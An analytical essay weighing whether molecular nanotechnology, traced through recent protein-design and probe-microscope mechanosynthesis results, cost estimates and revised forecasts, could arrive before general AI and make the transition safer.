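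In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for known small binding proteins. For one target, 75 of 88 designs bound, but for another only 8 of 59 did. For three entirely new shapes, 14 of 107 proteins bound. The model also redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 versions bound.

GPT-6.2 falls short of general AI, but it is not narrow. Specialized programs do about as well at protein design, so its results don't show that the task needs such a broad system. The original RFdiffusion study reported higher success rates than GPT-6.2's, although OpenAI points out that these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and what they count as binding. According to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, Joy Jiao, said that key stages still need specialized systems.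 Some scientists suspect that the language models partly reproduce their training data. OpenAI's evidence against this is that, for one new structure, the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

But general-purpose models are catching up quickly. UA.News also reports that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted sequences better than specialized protein models did in a test on little-known bacterial proteins. A soft-path project could probably avoid general-purpose AI today without much harm to its protein design, but that may not be true in a few years.

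Binding is also much easier than what a positioning device has to do. A binder only has to fit a surface and stick to it, while a machine part has to hold its load, move, and let go at the right time. Suppose a device needs ten new parts and each design has an 11% chance of working. If engineers can test each part separately, they need about nine attempts per part. If they can only test the finished device, the chance that all ten parts work is about one in four billion. Success rates like GPT-6.2's are therefore very useful to a laboratory that can make and test hundreds of candidates, but nearly useless for designing a whole machine on a computer and expecting it to work the first time.

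### The hard path

Since 1990, physicists have used probe microscopes to slide atoms across surfaces. Zyvex Labs, a Texas company, sells a machine that uses electric current from a microscope tip to remove hydrogen atoms from silicon, with a resolution of 0.77 nanometres. Mechanosynthesis is harder because it uses mechanical motion instead of current to make or break chemical bonds. Once that worked, engineers would still have to build three-dimensional parts, reload the tools, run many tips in parallel and eventually make machinery that can replace the microscope.

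The most important recent results come from papers by CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, with co-authors including Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope has a sharp metal tip, but nobody knows exactly how its last few atoms are arranged, and they can move during an experiment. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes a solution that swaps the two sides. The moving probe ends in a flat, clean silicon crystal, where structures are built. Tall molecules stand on the opposite surface, and each acts as a very sharp tip that images the probe.

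The molecules are also the chemical tools. Each has three legs, a rigid cage with a germanium atom at the top, and a pair of carbon atoms attached to the germanium. An iodine atom caps the carbon pair until a voltage removes the iodine, leaving a highly reactive end. The operator then sets the voltage to zero and moves the probe towards the molecule and back. If nothing has changed, the next approach goes 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper. Afterwards the operator moves to a fresh molecule and uses it to inspect the site.

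Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove single, chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon in 27 of 28 trials. Unlike in Ho and Lee's 1999 experiment, no current flowed during the reaction, so this is mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense. The equipment also positions the reactants to within 0.1 nanometres, the precision Drexler's designs require.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) added carbon to a silicon surface in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They removed two nearby hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses to make a reactive spot, then brought up a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms. The pair bonded to the silicon and came off the tool as the probe pulled away. They placed nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a four-carbon chain, and then built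 two such chains side by side. The structures stayed intact for days at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

The same tool was much less predictable on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the tool to only remove silicon. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which grips the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the temperature of liquid nitrogen (77 K).

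| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
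| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

These results weaken Smalley's argument that a tool could not control such reactions or let go of what it held. They also add several to the list of reliable reactions, which he thought might be very short.

They are still a long way from manufacturing. If errors are independent, the chance of completing all four carbon steps in the table without a mistake is about 70%. At a 93% success rate per step, a structure with a hundred steps would be built correctly about once in 1,400 attempts. Even 163 successes in a row only show that the failure rate is probably below 2%. Drexler expects about one error in a trillion operations, and confirming that rate directly would take about three trillion flawless operations.

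Error correction makes this less daunting. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, Blue and colleagues saw it and removed it. But the operator currently scans the site after every approach, which takes time. None of the three papers gives a speed. At one transfer per minute, which is probably generous, a single tip would take about 170,000 years to place all the carbon in a block of diamond one micrometre wide.

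*Mechanosynthesis*, a cryonics newsletter's review of the papers, lists what is still missing: tool reloading, more kinds of reaction, automatic error correction, parallel operation, useful three-dimensional products and independent replication. The next reactions CBN is working on involve carbon groups that also contain hydrogen and are not symmetrical, so the tool has to control which way they face as well as where they go. Without reloading, each tool molecule works only once, and chemists outside the microscope have to make every replacement. A factory with this limitation couldn't make its own tools, and so couldn't copy itself.

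Parallel operation may be the largest gap. gene-h's *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon* (2026), a Hacker News discussion thread, includes a comment under the name jeremybarton, which matches one of CBN's co-authors. The commenter writes that the question of whether mechanosynthesis can be done is settled, and that the next problem is making "LOTS of manipulators". The commenter suggests either using atomically precise methods to build manipulators that copy themselves, or building cruder manipulators from proteins, DNA origami and nanoelectronics and using those to make better ones. The second option would combine the soft path's large numbers of manipulators with the hard path's precision.

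### What AI adds to design and simulation

The CBN work shows that people can get this far without general AI, and apparently without much AI of any kind. The papers describe calculations with conventional quantum-chemistry software. Blue and colleagues say they used Microsoft Copilot to simulate referee comments on a draft, and they mention machine learning as one way to sort microscope images. The commenter in gene-h's thread also says the field didn't need AI "to start down the path".

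Designing a few small tools is much easier than designing a factory, and AI could help more as the designs grow. In an online discussion of MIRI's views, one reader imagined a narrow system called "Alpha Quantum" that would learn to predict the behaviour of almost any arrangement of atoms. Engineers would drag atoms into place on a screen, and an optimizer would look for a more efficient motor or a smaller logic gate. The first machine would be a single nanoscale arm, controlled entirely by ordinary-sized electronics outside it. The idea is attractive because the system would have almost no information about people, and so little means of deceiving or manipulating anyone.

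Another reader objected that nanotechnology already has some blueprints, and that the unsolved problem is how to build what they describe. This seems right for now, since *Nanosystems* described more machinery in 1992 than anyone can build today. But better simulation would also help with assembly, because researchers could use it to identify tools and reactions to try.

How much it would help depends on its accuracy. Exact quantum calculations are possible only for the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations, most often density functional theory, which estimates the energy of a group of atoms from the density of its electrons. The simplest versions of this method badly handle van der Waals forces, the weak attractions that dominate between parts that are not bonded together, but chemists routinely add corrections, and Cowie and colleagues used one. In another online discussion,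 the head of a company that is trying to build Drexler-style nanotechnology overstated this problem, arguing that the method ignores these forces. He also said that simulations of diamond-building reactions that needed little computing power had given precise predictions that then failed in the laboratory.

His second point fits the new results better. When the probe pulls away from a carbon pair, either of two bonds can break. Using small model molecules, Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the bond to the tool and 5.139 for the bond to the silicon. If the weaker bond always broke, the carbon would stay on the tool. In the experiments it nearly always went to the silicon. A fuller simulation of the whole motion reproduces that outcome, so simulation can work here. But the two energies differ by only about 1%, and it took an experiment to find out which result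 was correct.

Machine learning can make such simulations faster. Researchers have trained programs to predict the forces between atoms with a fraction of the usual computation, and one of them, trained on crystals, also worked well for liquids and gases. Their reliability is harder to judge for strained, reactive structures that nobody has made. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, about a specialized protein model, similarly argues that in biology a better score in computer tests is often a poor guide to whether a design will be more useful in practice.

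### Whether experiment is the bottleneck

A computational physicist who reviewed the history of diamond mechanosynthesis in 2023 found that the Nanofactory Collaboration had published about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, all of them theoretical or computational. One paper modelled a tool that held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms. In the simulation, the pair bonded easily to a diamond surface, but pulling the tool away usually ripped it off again, and deposition failed four times out of five. A version with silicon atoms failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked reliably. The modellers also found that two loaded tools would stick together if they met.

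Only one experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at Nottingham, joined the collaboration. It spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurred images. Moriarty explained in an interview that diamond damages the microscope tip, which researchers then have to move to a metal sample, repair and bring back. Silicon is much easier to work with because researchers can clean its surface by heating it to about 1,200 °C, and can often restore the tip by pressing it gently into the surface. His group switched to silicon and mechanically flipped atoms between two positions, but did not succeed in depositing any.

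The physicist concluded that the theorists' work on tools had been useless in practice because nobody could see a diamond surface well enough to use the tools. A theorist is unlikely to predict a problem like this, and a faster computer would not have solved it. On this view, AI might speed up calculations, image analysis and tip preparation, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why experiments failed. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) similarly reports that major gains from AI have come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because progress in biology depends on laboratory work.

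Events since 2023 have shown that part of this account was wrong. The physicist thought the research was close to dead, but it had moved into a private company. According to a biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, one of the principal scientists at Canadian Bank Note (CBN) joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 with two leading proponents of the diamond approach, and CBN bought the firm in 2017. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by a member of the team, explains that the team filed patent applications instead of publishing journal articles until August 2025. The lack of published papers was therefore poor evidence that research had stopped, and the same may be true of other companies now.

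The theoretical work was also useful. CBN's carbon-placing tool is a diamond-like cage that uses germanium to hold a carbon pair, much as the earlier papers proposed. Moriarty said in 2023 that routinely picking up and dropping an atom was much harder than sliding it across a surface, and that nobody had built even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a probe. CBN can now drop carbon pairs routinely, but a four-atom chain is hardly a three-dimensional structure.

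The physicist's main argument still holds, and the CBN results support it in some ways. The company works on silicon, as Moriarty's group ended up doing. Its progress depended on clean probes, a new kind of microscope and custom-made molecules, and its first experimental paper came 17 years after the founding team moved into industry. Better design software would have shortened some of that work, but probably not most of it.

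### The replies from protein folding and from superintelligence

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* extends the argument to AI much more capable than people, arguing that no amount of intelligence can replace missing data. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already measured how every chip on it behaves. No comparable data exists for nanomachines, so somebody has to build prototypes, see how they fail, and try again. For now, this requires good laboratories staffed by people.

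Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that the same reasoning would have failed for proteins. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold, which is far short of superintelligence, later predicted folding well. Yudkowsky had claimed only that a superintelligence could find special proteins that fold unusually predictably, which is easier than predicting how natural ones fold. Other readers answered that AlphaFold still makes mistakes in some regions of proteins, and that small errors accumulate in a machine with many parts.

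AlphaFold is a good precedent for using narrow AI, but a weaker one for doing without experiments, because it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory over half a century. The success rates in the three CBN papers come from 739 attempts, all on silicon and with closely related tools. A comparable program for mechanosynthesis would need far more data, and the obvious way to get it would be to run many microscopes automatically.

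A passage from Drexler's *Radical Abundance*, which another reader quoted in the discussion, offers a middle ground between the two positions. Engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Even now, they measure the strength of a particular steel from a sample rather than calculating it from first principles, and then use that measurement in many designs. Nanotechnology might work the same way, with a limited set of experiments on standard parts and large safety margins to cover what the experiments missed. This would reduce the number of experiments needed but not eliminate them.

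Most replies to the 2023 review made a different argument. One reader accepted that ordinary human science probably won't produce atomically precise manufacturing within a lifetime, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He suggested that they could direct people to do laboratory work and build automated laboratories, perhaps in less than a year. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory-like machine, but admitted that he had little basis for the number. The physicist answered that building the laboratories alone could easily take longer than a year.

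This reply doesn't help the nanotechnology proposal, because it grants that people working without general AI would be too slow. If experiments are the bottleneck, general AI adds less, and it is more plausible that people can do the work without it. But progress would then be slow, which makes it harder to finish before somebody builds general AI. If clever design is the bottleneck, progress could be quick, but general AI would have a large advantage over human engineers.

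### MIRI's view, and whether the designer must understand minds

In discussions that MIRI published in 2021, Yudkowsky held that developing nanotechnology would require dangerously capable AI. Some readers took him to mean only that such an AI would be enough to produce it. A commenter who had summarized MIRI's views elsewhere said that Yudkowsky thinks general AI is both necessary and sufficient, given realistic levels of future investment in each technology. Much larger investment in nanotechnology could therefore change that conclusion.

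Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was slightly more open to the idea. The same commenter says Soares thinks that if there were a "sphexish" way to build nanosystems that could save the world, it should immediately become the top priority. "Sphexish", a word taken from a wasp that repeats a fixed routine, here describes a system that works by something like reflex, without strategic thought. Soares doesn't expect such a method to be feasible, but he considers it one of the least unlikely ways he can name for things to go well.

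In a separate exchange, under an essay by Drexler on using superintelligent systems safely, one reader suggested that the technologies required for a pivotal act might be impossible to design without reasoning about minds, and asked how anyone could know otherwise. If so, a system that knows only physics and chemistry won't be enough. Yudkowsky replied that biology and known physics give high confidence that engineers could make machines from strongly bonded molecules that would be "to bacteria as airplanes to birds." This answers the reader's other doubt, about feasibility, but not the question about minds. Another participant told Yudkowsky that he was skipping the intermediate steps and the large amount of labour, probably robotic, that they would take. A large collection of papers from different laboratories with different equipment is consistent with many versions of the facts, and even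 a superintelligence couldn't tell from the papers alone which version is true.

Designing a molecular factory's gears, motors and reaction tools is a physics problem, and nothing in the CBN papers required a model of human behaviour. Managing the project and deciding how to use the factory do require an understanding of people, because someone must hire staff, keep secrets, choose what to make and predict how rivals will respond. Humans can do all of this themselves. An AI would need to reason about people if it ran the entire project, but not if it only designed parts such as bearings. Narrow AI therefore looks safer in a project that humans manage, although the humans would have to do most of the coordination.

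### Which steps need general AI

Nobody has identified a step that definitely needs it. The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones.

| Step | Status in late 2026 | Is general AI needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing proteins and DNA structures | Routine | No |
| Adding and removing atoms with one probe | Demonstrated for a few reactions | No |
| Programmable positioning device in water | Only simple components exist | Probably not |
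| Wider set of reactions, and reloadable tools | Not demonstrated | Probably not |
| Stiff three-dimensional parts | Not demonstrated | Probably not |
| Large numbers of manipulators in parallel | Not demonstrated | Unknown |
| Design and debugging of a complete nanofactory | Not demonstrated | Unknown |

The steps marked "probably not" look like extensions of work that laboratories already do. Each is a limited problem whose result people can check, and narrow AI can suggest candidates, speed up simulations and read microscope images. These steps may still take a long time.

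The last two steps are different because so many parts have to work together. A fault in a sorting rotor could damage a tool several stages later, and the factory might contain many trillions of parts. Chip design suggests that people could manage this complexity. Engineers use conventional software to design chips with more than 100 billion transistors, because they test a small set of standard components thoroughly and then treat each one as a block with known behaviour. A nanofactory could also be built from huge numbers of copies of a fairly small set of designs.

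Chip designers inherited their components from decades of slower, simpler chips that were worth selling. Nanotechnology has no comparable library of tested parts, and nobody knows how many parts it would need or how differently they would behave when packed closely together. If a few hundred well-tested parts are enough, human engineers with narrow AI tools might be able to complete the remaining development. If every new combination produces new faults, the project would need far more engineering thought than a human team can supply, and general AI might be the only practical source of it.

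## Money, people and time needed, compared with the AI route

Without general AI, engineers would need more money and time, and nanofactories have so far received little money. In 2022, Snodin guessed that $10–100 million a year went into work that was fairly well directed towards advanced nanotechnology, mostly at Zyvex Labs and CBN. In 2014, Chris Phoenix had put spending at about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). Phoenix assumed there were no secret projects, but the firm that CBN later bought was already working without publishing, so some of the difference may be hidden spending rather than growth.

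Zyvex and CBN both follow the hard path. Snodin thought this less promising than the soft path, though he says he got that view mostly from people around him, who may have got it from Drexler. He also wrote that if progress turned out to be much easier than it looked, the most likely reason might be quick results from probe microscopes. CBN's recent papers are a modest step in that direction, so the money may have been better spent than he thought.

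Most public money for nanotechnology has gone to work other than nanofactories. Open Philanthropy notes that the 2015 US federal budget gave more than $1.5 billion to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which had no focused programme on nanofactories. In 2013 the Foresight Institute, the best-known nonprofit promoting molecular nanotechnology, had revenue of $814,135, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had revenue of $2,194.

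### Growing the field and finishing the technology

In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones says that £10 million a year for ten years would probably lead to progress. Open Philanthropy gives his estimate as about $150 million over ten years. This is the cost of growing a field, not of building a nanofactory. Jones would have spent the money on the theory of molecular machines, an artificial fuel for them, chemical computing, and perhaps something like artificial bacteria. All of this is soft nanotechnology, and he doubts that soft machines can be used to develop hard ones.

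Other estimates cover a first prototype. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016) describes a "molecular 3D printer", a self-assembled device that would work in solution and join blocks of a few hundred atoms at positions set by outside signals. This is roughly the second stage of the soft path. Marblestone, then at MIT, thought that several successful laboratories would have to change their priorities, and that this would cost about $10 million per laboratory over five years, or $50 million in total. Drexler estimated $10–20 million a year for three to five years, shared among three to six groups, or $30–100 million in total. Both wanted several laboratories on each problem because any one group's approach might well fail.

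The only estimates for the finished technology are round numbers. Robert Freitas expected it to take 20 years and about $1 billion, according to the Foresight Institute's *advanced nanofactories in twenty years*. An estimate on the Lifeboat Foundation's website puts the first phase, which would produce very simple diamond structures, at about $5 million over five years. It comes with a warning that the whole project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much, or worse. CBN took years to place its first carbon atoms, on silicon rather than diamond, which supports the warning about time.

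A comment under Snodin's essay, apparently by Peter McCluskey, who had been involved in a relevant startup, gives a more optimistic estimate. He guessed that the work would take less than ten years and about a billion dollars, provided that the organization was at least as competent as the Apollo programme. Drexler thinks the work needs systems engineering that small laboratories don't do, so a funder couldn't simply give more grants to existing groups.

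Turner (2025), in *Cost Estimates*, a self-published note, tries to calculate the cost from the bottom up. Philip Turner asks what it would take to build one nanoscale machine that can copy itself, using probe microscopes like CBN's. In his optimistic case:

- the machine has 40 million atoms
- each atom takes 1.55 reactions, and each reaction takes 80 operations of the microscope
- each operation takes 60 seconds, because the crystals that move the probe keep drifting after they should have stopped.

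Multiplying these gives about 9,400 years of work for one microscope. Turner allows for 11 designs before one works, which raises the total to about 104,000 years. With 3,500 microscopes running at once, the job takes 30 years and costs $540 million. In his pessimistic case, the machine has 204 million atoms and needs 200 designs. Even with 20,000 microscopes, the work takes 1,300 years and costs $1.7 trillion.

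If engineers could eliminate the drift, Turner's range would fall to 2–30 years and $3.5 million to $40 billion. He leaves out failed reactions, guesses several of his inputs, and covers only one self-copying machine rather than a factory. But his calculation shows why nobody has a good estimate of the cost of finishing, since one improvement in how a microscope moves its probe could matter more than a hundredfold increase in the budget.

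| Goal | Who estimated it | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in soft nanotechnology | Jones | £100 million | 10 years |
| Molecular 3D printer | Marblestone | about $50 million | 5 years |
| Molecular 3D printer | Drexler | $30–100 million | 3–5 years |
| Very simple diamond structures | Lifeboat Foundation's page | about $5 million | 5 years |
| Nanofactory | Freitas | about $1 billion | 20 years |
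| Drexler-style nanotechnology | McCluskey (apparently) | about $1 billion | under 10 years |
| One self-copying machine, present microscopes | Turner | $540 million to $1.7 trillion | 30–1,300 years |

### What the AI route spends

AI spending is far larger. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors it expected capital expenditure of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion, or roughly $500 billion in total. Some of this has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But even if only half counts, that $250 billion is 2,500 times the top of Snodin's range for nanotechnology. At that rate, the three companies would take about a day and a half to spend the $1 billion that Freitas asked for.

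This money quickly becomes usable equipment. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its September 2026 ranking of data centres puts the largest, Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. An AI company can order more chips of a kind that already works, whereas a nanotechnology project with the same money would first have to invent faster probe microscopes, because even thousands of the existing ones would be too slow.

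AI also has many more researchers. NeurIPS, one of several large machine-learning conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025, while the published experimental work on carbon mechanosynthesis comes almost entirely from one company. Phoenix thought a useful start would need only a biochemist, a mechanical engineer, a condensed-matter physicist and perhaps an industrial designer, along with their students. Such a team could design tools for others to use, but he didn't expect this approach to produce a nanofactory soon.

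### Why early AI products pay for later ones

An AI company can sell a system that is far from general AI. A program that writes passable text or fixes some software bugs has customers right away, and those customers will pay for a better one. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Its computing capacity grew almost as fast, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Investors still supply much of the money, but they can see sales growing as the models improve.

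Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, an undated essay that looks ahead to the 2010s, predicted this pattern. It said that AI would attract more investment as it became useful, that progress would speed up as a result, and that no comparable effort would appear in nanotechnology.

The early steps towards a nanofactory produce little that can be sold. An X made of eighteen carbon atoms is a scientific achievement, but it has no market. According to Open Philanthropy's notes on a 2016 workshop, most participants concluded that ordinary self-assembly could already make anything useful that a first molecular printer could. More ambitious products would be harder to make and therefore harder to fund. Jones told GiveWell that even the most patient investors generally want a return within five years, which this work could not offer.

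The soft path is a partial exception. Designed proteins and DNA structures may be useful in medicine, and Jones thinks this is why the soft path has probably had more funding. But a drug developer wants a protein that binds to its target and has no reason to pay for one that moves a building block two nanometres. Christian Schafmeister, a chemist at Temple University, makes rigid molecular building blocks that would suit a molecular printer. He struggled to find funding even when he proposed them as industrial catalysts, a much more conventional use.

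The first company to succeed might not earn much either. In the comment under Snodin's essay, McCluskey predicts that the first usable assembler will be hard to use and that anyone who gets one will use it to make better versions. A company that sold assemblers would be equipping its competitors. An AI company is better protected because it can sell a model's answers without handing over the model.

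A government or a very rich patron could still fund molecular nanotechnology. The Apollo programme did not need paying customers, and the Department of Energy official who helped fund the 2016 workshop thought a prototype could probably get funding regardless of its practical use. But a patron would have to keep paying for ten or twenty years with few results to show outsiders, while AI companies offered a return much sooner.

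### What an extra dollar buys

Neglect is usually a reason to expect good value from extra money, because the first researchers in a field can take the easiest problems. Another $10 million a year would raise nanotechnology spending by 10–100% on Snodin's figures, compared with a 0.004% increase in the $250 billion for AI.

But a larger percentage increase in funding doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of a safe transition. If a nanofactory costs $1 billion to finish, $10 million pays for 1% of it, or 0.1% if the cost rises tenfold, and a partly built nanofactory can't end the period of danger. For a donor who wants a safe transition, the realistic alternative is AI safety research or governance rather than a data centre, and a small donation also goes further there than in AI development.

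How much new funding could achieve depends partly on why the field is neglected. Drexler thinks misconceptions about feasibility and a lack of coordination are holding it back (Beckstead, 2014, *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014*). If so, funding a focused programme could achieve a lot. Jones disagrees. He estimates that investment in scanning tunnelling microscopy has been on the order of £1 billion, and says that funding for moving atoms declined because the early work did not lead to the advances people hoped for. He thinks the science is hard and that progress would mostly remain slow even with more money.

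CBN, a team with a clear goal, achieved things that academic groups had not, which supports Drexler, but the work took many years, which supports Jones. The best reason to spend more now is therefore to find out who is right. Jones's suggested $2 million of preliminary studies, or a molecular printer at $30–100 million, would test whether a focused effort moves faster. These are small sums for a government, but they would produce information about the nanotechnology route and very little protection from AI in the next few years.

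### The record of forecasts

Some of the dates predicted for nanotechnology have already passed. In January 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky listed "grey goo" and a nuclear war provoked by nanotechnology as the most probable ways for humanity to die. In *Major Technologies*, he expected the matter to be settled one way or the other by 2025, with a range of 2005 to 2040. Two months later he gave more specific dates in a message quoted in den Otter's reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). His most realistic date for a war fought with nanotechnology was before 2015, and the earliest was 2003. His most realistic date for AI able to improve itself to superhuman level was 2020. In 2000, *The Plan to Singularity* proposed a target of 2010 for such AI, so that it would arrive before more destructive technologies.

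The nanotechnology forecast failed badly. In late 2026, more than a decade after his date, nobody has a nanofactory or weapons made by one. His AI date was also too early, but AI has come much closer to what he described. He therefore got the order wrong as well as the dates, and he had wanted to hurry AI because he expected nanotechnology first. Den Otter told him at the time that he was overestimating nanotechnology and underestimating the threat from superhuman intelligence, a judgment that has held up better.

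More cautious forecasts have held up so far, although they are harder to test. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler correctly predicted that nanofactories would not arrive within ten years, but added that a well-organized effort might build them in that time. According to Beckstead's earlier notes, he said that success within ten years of starting a well-funded programme would be "hard to rule out", and that it would take a long time without a change of direction. Phoenix likewise thought that a secret government project might need as little as ten years. Nobody has publicly started such a programme, so the ten-year estimate is untested. It also describes what might be possible with everything in place, and Drexler and Phoenix had the shortest timelines of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed.

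In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson estimated the time remaining from past progress instead. He guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and concluded that the rest would take one to three centuries. At a steady pace, his numbers give slightly less, 63 years if the world had come 30% of the way and 243 if it had come 10%.

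Snodin guessed in 2022 that the world had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace, the other 90% would take 315 years. But his median date, if the technology is feasible, is 2110, only 88 years after his guess, so he expects progress to average more than three times its past speed. That is plausible if AI helps or a serious research field appears. He calls the date "very made up", and it depends heavily on when he expects transformative AI.

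Snodin gives a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. Daniel Eth, his former colleague, told him 1% for roughly the same event. One reader with technical objections thought even 1% was far too high and put the chance below 1 in 10,000. The reader knew of no current research programme that could get there by 2040 and thought even a megaproject would have slim odds. Snodin replied that such confidence is hard to justify, and that his own estimate rests mainly on a scenario where AI just short of transformative speeds up the science.

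### Updating Snodin's sum

Snodin also estimates the chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 after transformative AI. He multiplies the chance of transformative AI by 2040, the chance that the nanotechnology is feasible, and the chance that someone develops it between the arrival of that AI and 2040, given the first two:

$$0.16 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \approx 0.03$$

He adds this 3% to the 1–2% for nanotechnology arriving first, for a total of 4–5%.

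The 16% now looks far too low. The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gives its authors' forecasts from November. All of them think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports a similar number from the Google DeepMind co-founder. These milestones are not identical to transformative AI, but someone who accepts either forecast should give transformative AI by 2040 a probability of at least 80%. Putting 0.8 in place of 0.16 gives

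$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

The last factor should change too. Snodin's 40% applied to worlds where transformative AI arrives before 2040, which in 2022 would often have meant the 2030s. If it arrives around 2029, that leaves about 11 years to develop nanotechnology by 2040. If his 40% assumed an average of seven years, and the chance of success is the same each year, 11 years would give 55% and raise the product to 22%. The factor could also be below 40%, because laboratory work may stay slow, or because governments or the AI systems may decide against building nanofactories.

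Physical feasibility doesn't depend on when AI arrives, so the 50% estimate for it should change only with evidence about nanotechnology. CBN's results are a reason to raise it slightly, but Snodin's 20–70% range matters more than that adjustment. With his original 40% for the last factor, that range gives an overall estimate of anywhere from 6% to 22%.

Nanotechnology is now less likely to come first, because it has lost most of the time in which it could do so. Snodin's calculation used an 84% probability of no transformative AI by 2040. If nearly all of his 1–2% chance of nanotechnology coming first came from that scenario, the chance within it was about 1.2–2.4%. The scenario now has a probability of only 20%, so the overall chance falls to roughly 0.25–0.5%.

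| | Snodin, 2022 | With 80% for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 16% | 80% |
| Advanced nanotechnology is feasible | 50% | 50% |
| Developed after that AI but by 2040 | 40% | 40–55% |
| Nanotechnology by 2040, after AI | 3% | 16–22% |
| Nanotechnology by 2040, before AI | 1–2% | 0.25–0.5% |

Faster AI therefore makes nanotechnology by 2040 several times more likely, but the proposal much less likely to work. On these numbers, if advanced nanotechnology exists in 2040, there is a 97–99% chance that transformative AI came first, compared with about 60–75% on Snodin's original numbers.

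### What this does to the timetable

If the late-2026 forecasts are roughly right, nanotechnology will not arrive before general AI unless someone stops general AI. A nanotechnology programme that started in January 2027 would finish in 2037 on the ten-year schedule that Drexler and Phoenix thought possible, and in 2047 on Freitas's schedule. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may well surpass top experts at nearly everything around 2028. More money can't close most of this gap, because it takes years to build laboratories, train people and find out which reactions work.

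AI forecasters could be as wrong as Yudkowsky was about nanotechnology. The AI Futures Project has changed its own dates a lot, and before the November update even its forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only even odds of AI replacing the best researchers before 2029. But even if a nanotechnology programme started now and met its most optimistic schedule, the AI forecasts would have to be about ten years too early for the two to finish at the same time.

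Narrow AI could shorten that schedule, but finishing by the end of 2028 would mean doing ten years of work in two. An AI that could speed up chemistry, engineering and laboratory management that much would probably be close to transformative itself.

The proposal therefore makes most sense if general AI has stalled or governments have halted it. If the technology is feasible and no transformative AI arrives by 2040, a well-run billion-dollar programme might have a 20% chance of success by then. That figure is an assumption, and the reader who gave odds of 1 in 10,000 would call it much too high. With a 50% chance of feasibility and a 20% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2040, the programme would have about a 2% chance of delivering nanotechnology first. If a halt were certain to last until 2040, the chance would be 10%.

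## What nanotechnology could do to end the period of danger

If a nanofactory arrives before general AI, perhaps because governments have halted AI research, its owner can make large amounts of machinery cheaply. But the transition is safe only if something then prevents any later catastrophe, including one from AI, and cheap production doesn't do this by itself.

To have lasting leverage over the long-term outcome, nanotechnology has to do more than be powerful. It has to end the danger, or keep the risk low until something else can end it. Suppose there is a 5% risk of global catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through ten years is about 60%. A technology that cuts the annual risk to 1% raises that chance to about 90%. But if the danger lasts for fifty years at that lower risk, the chance of getting through it falls back to about 60%.

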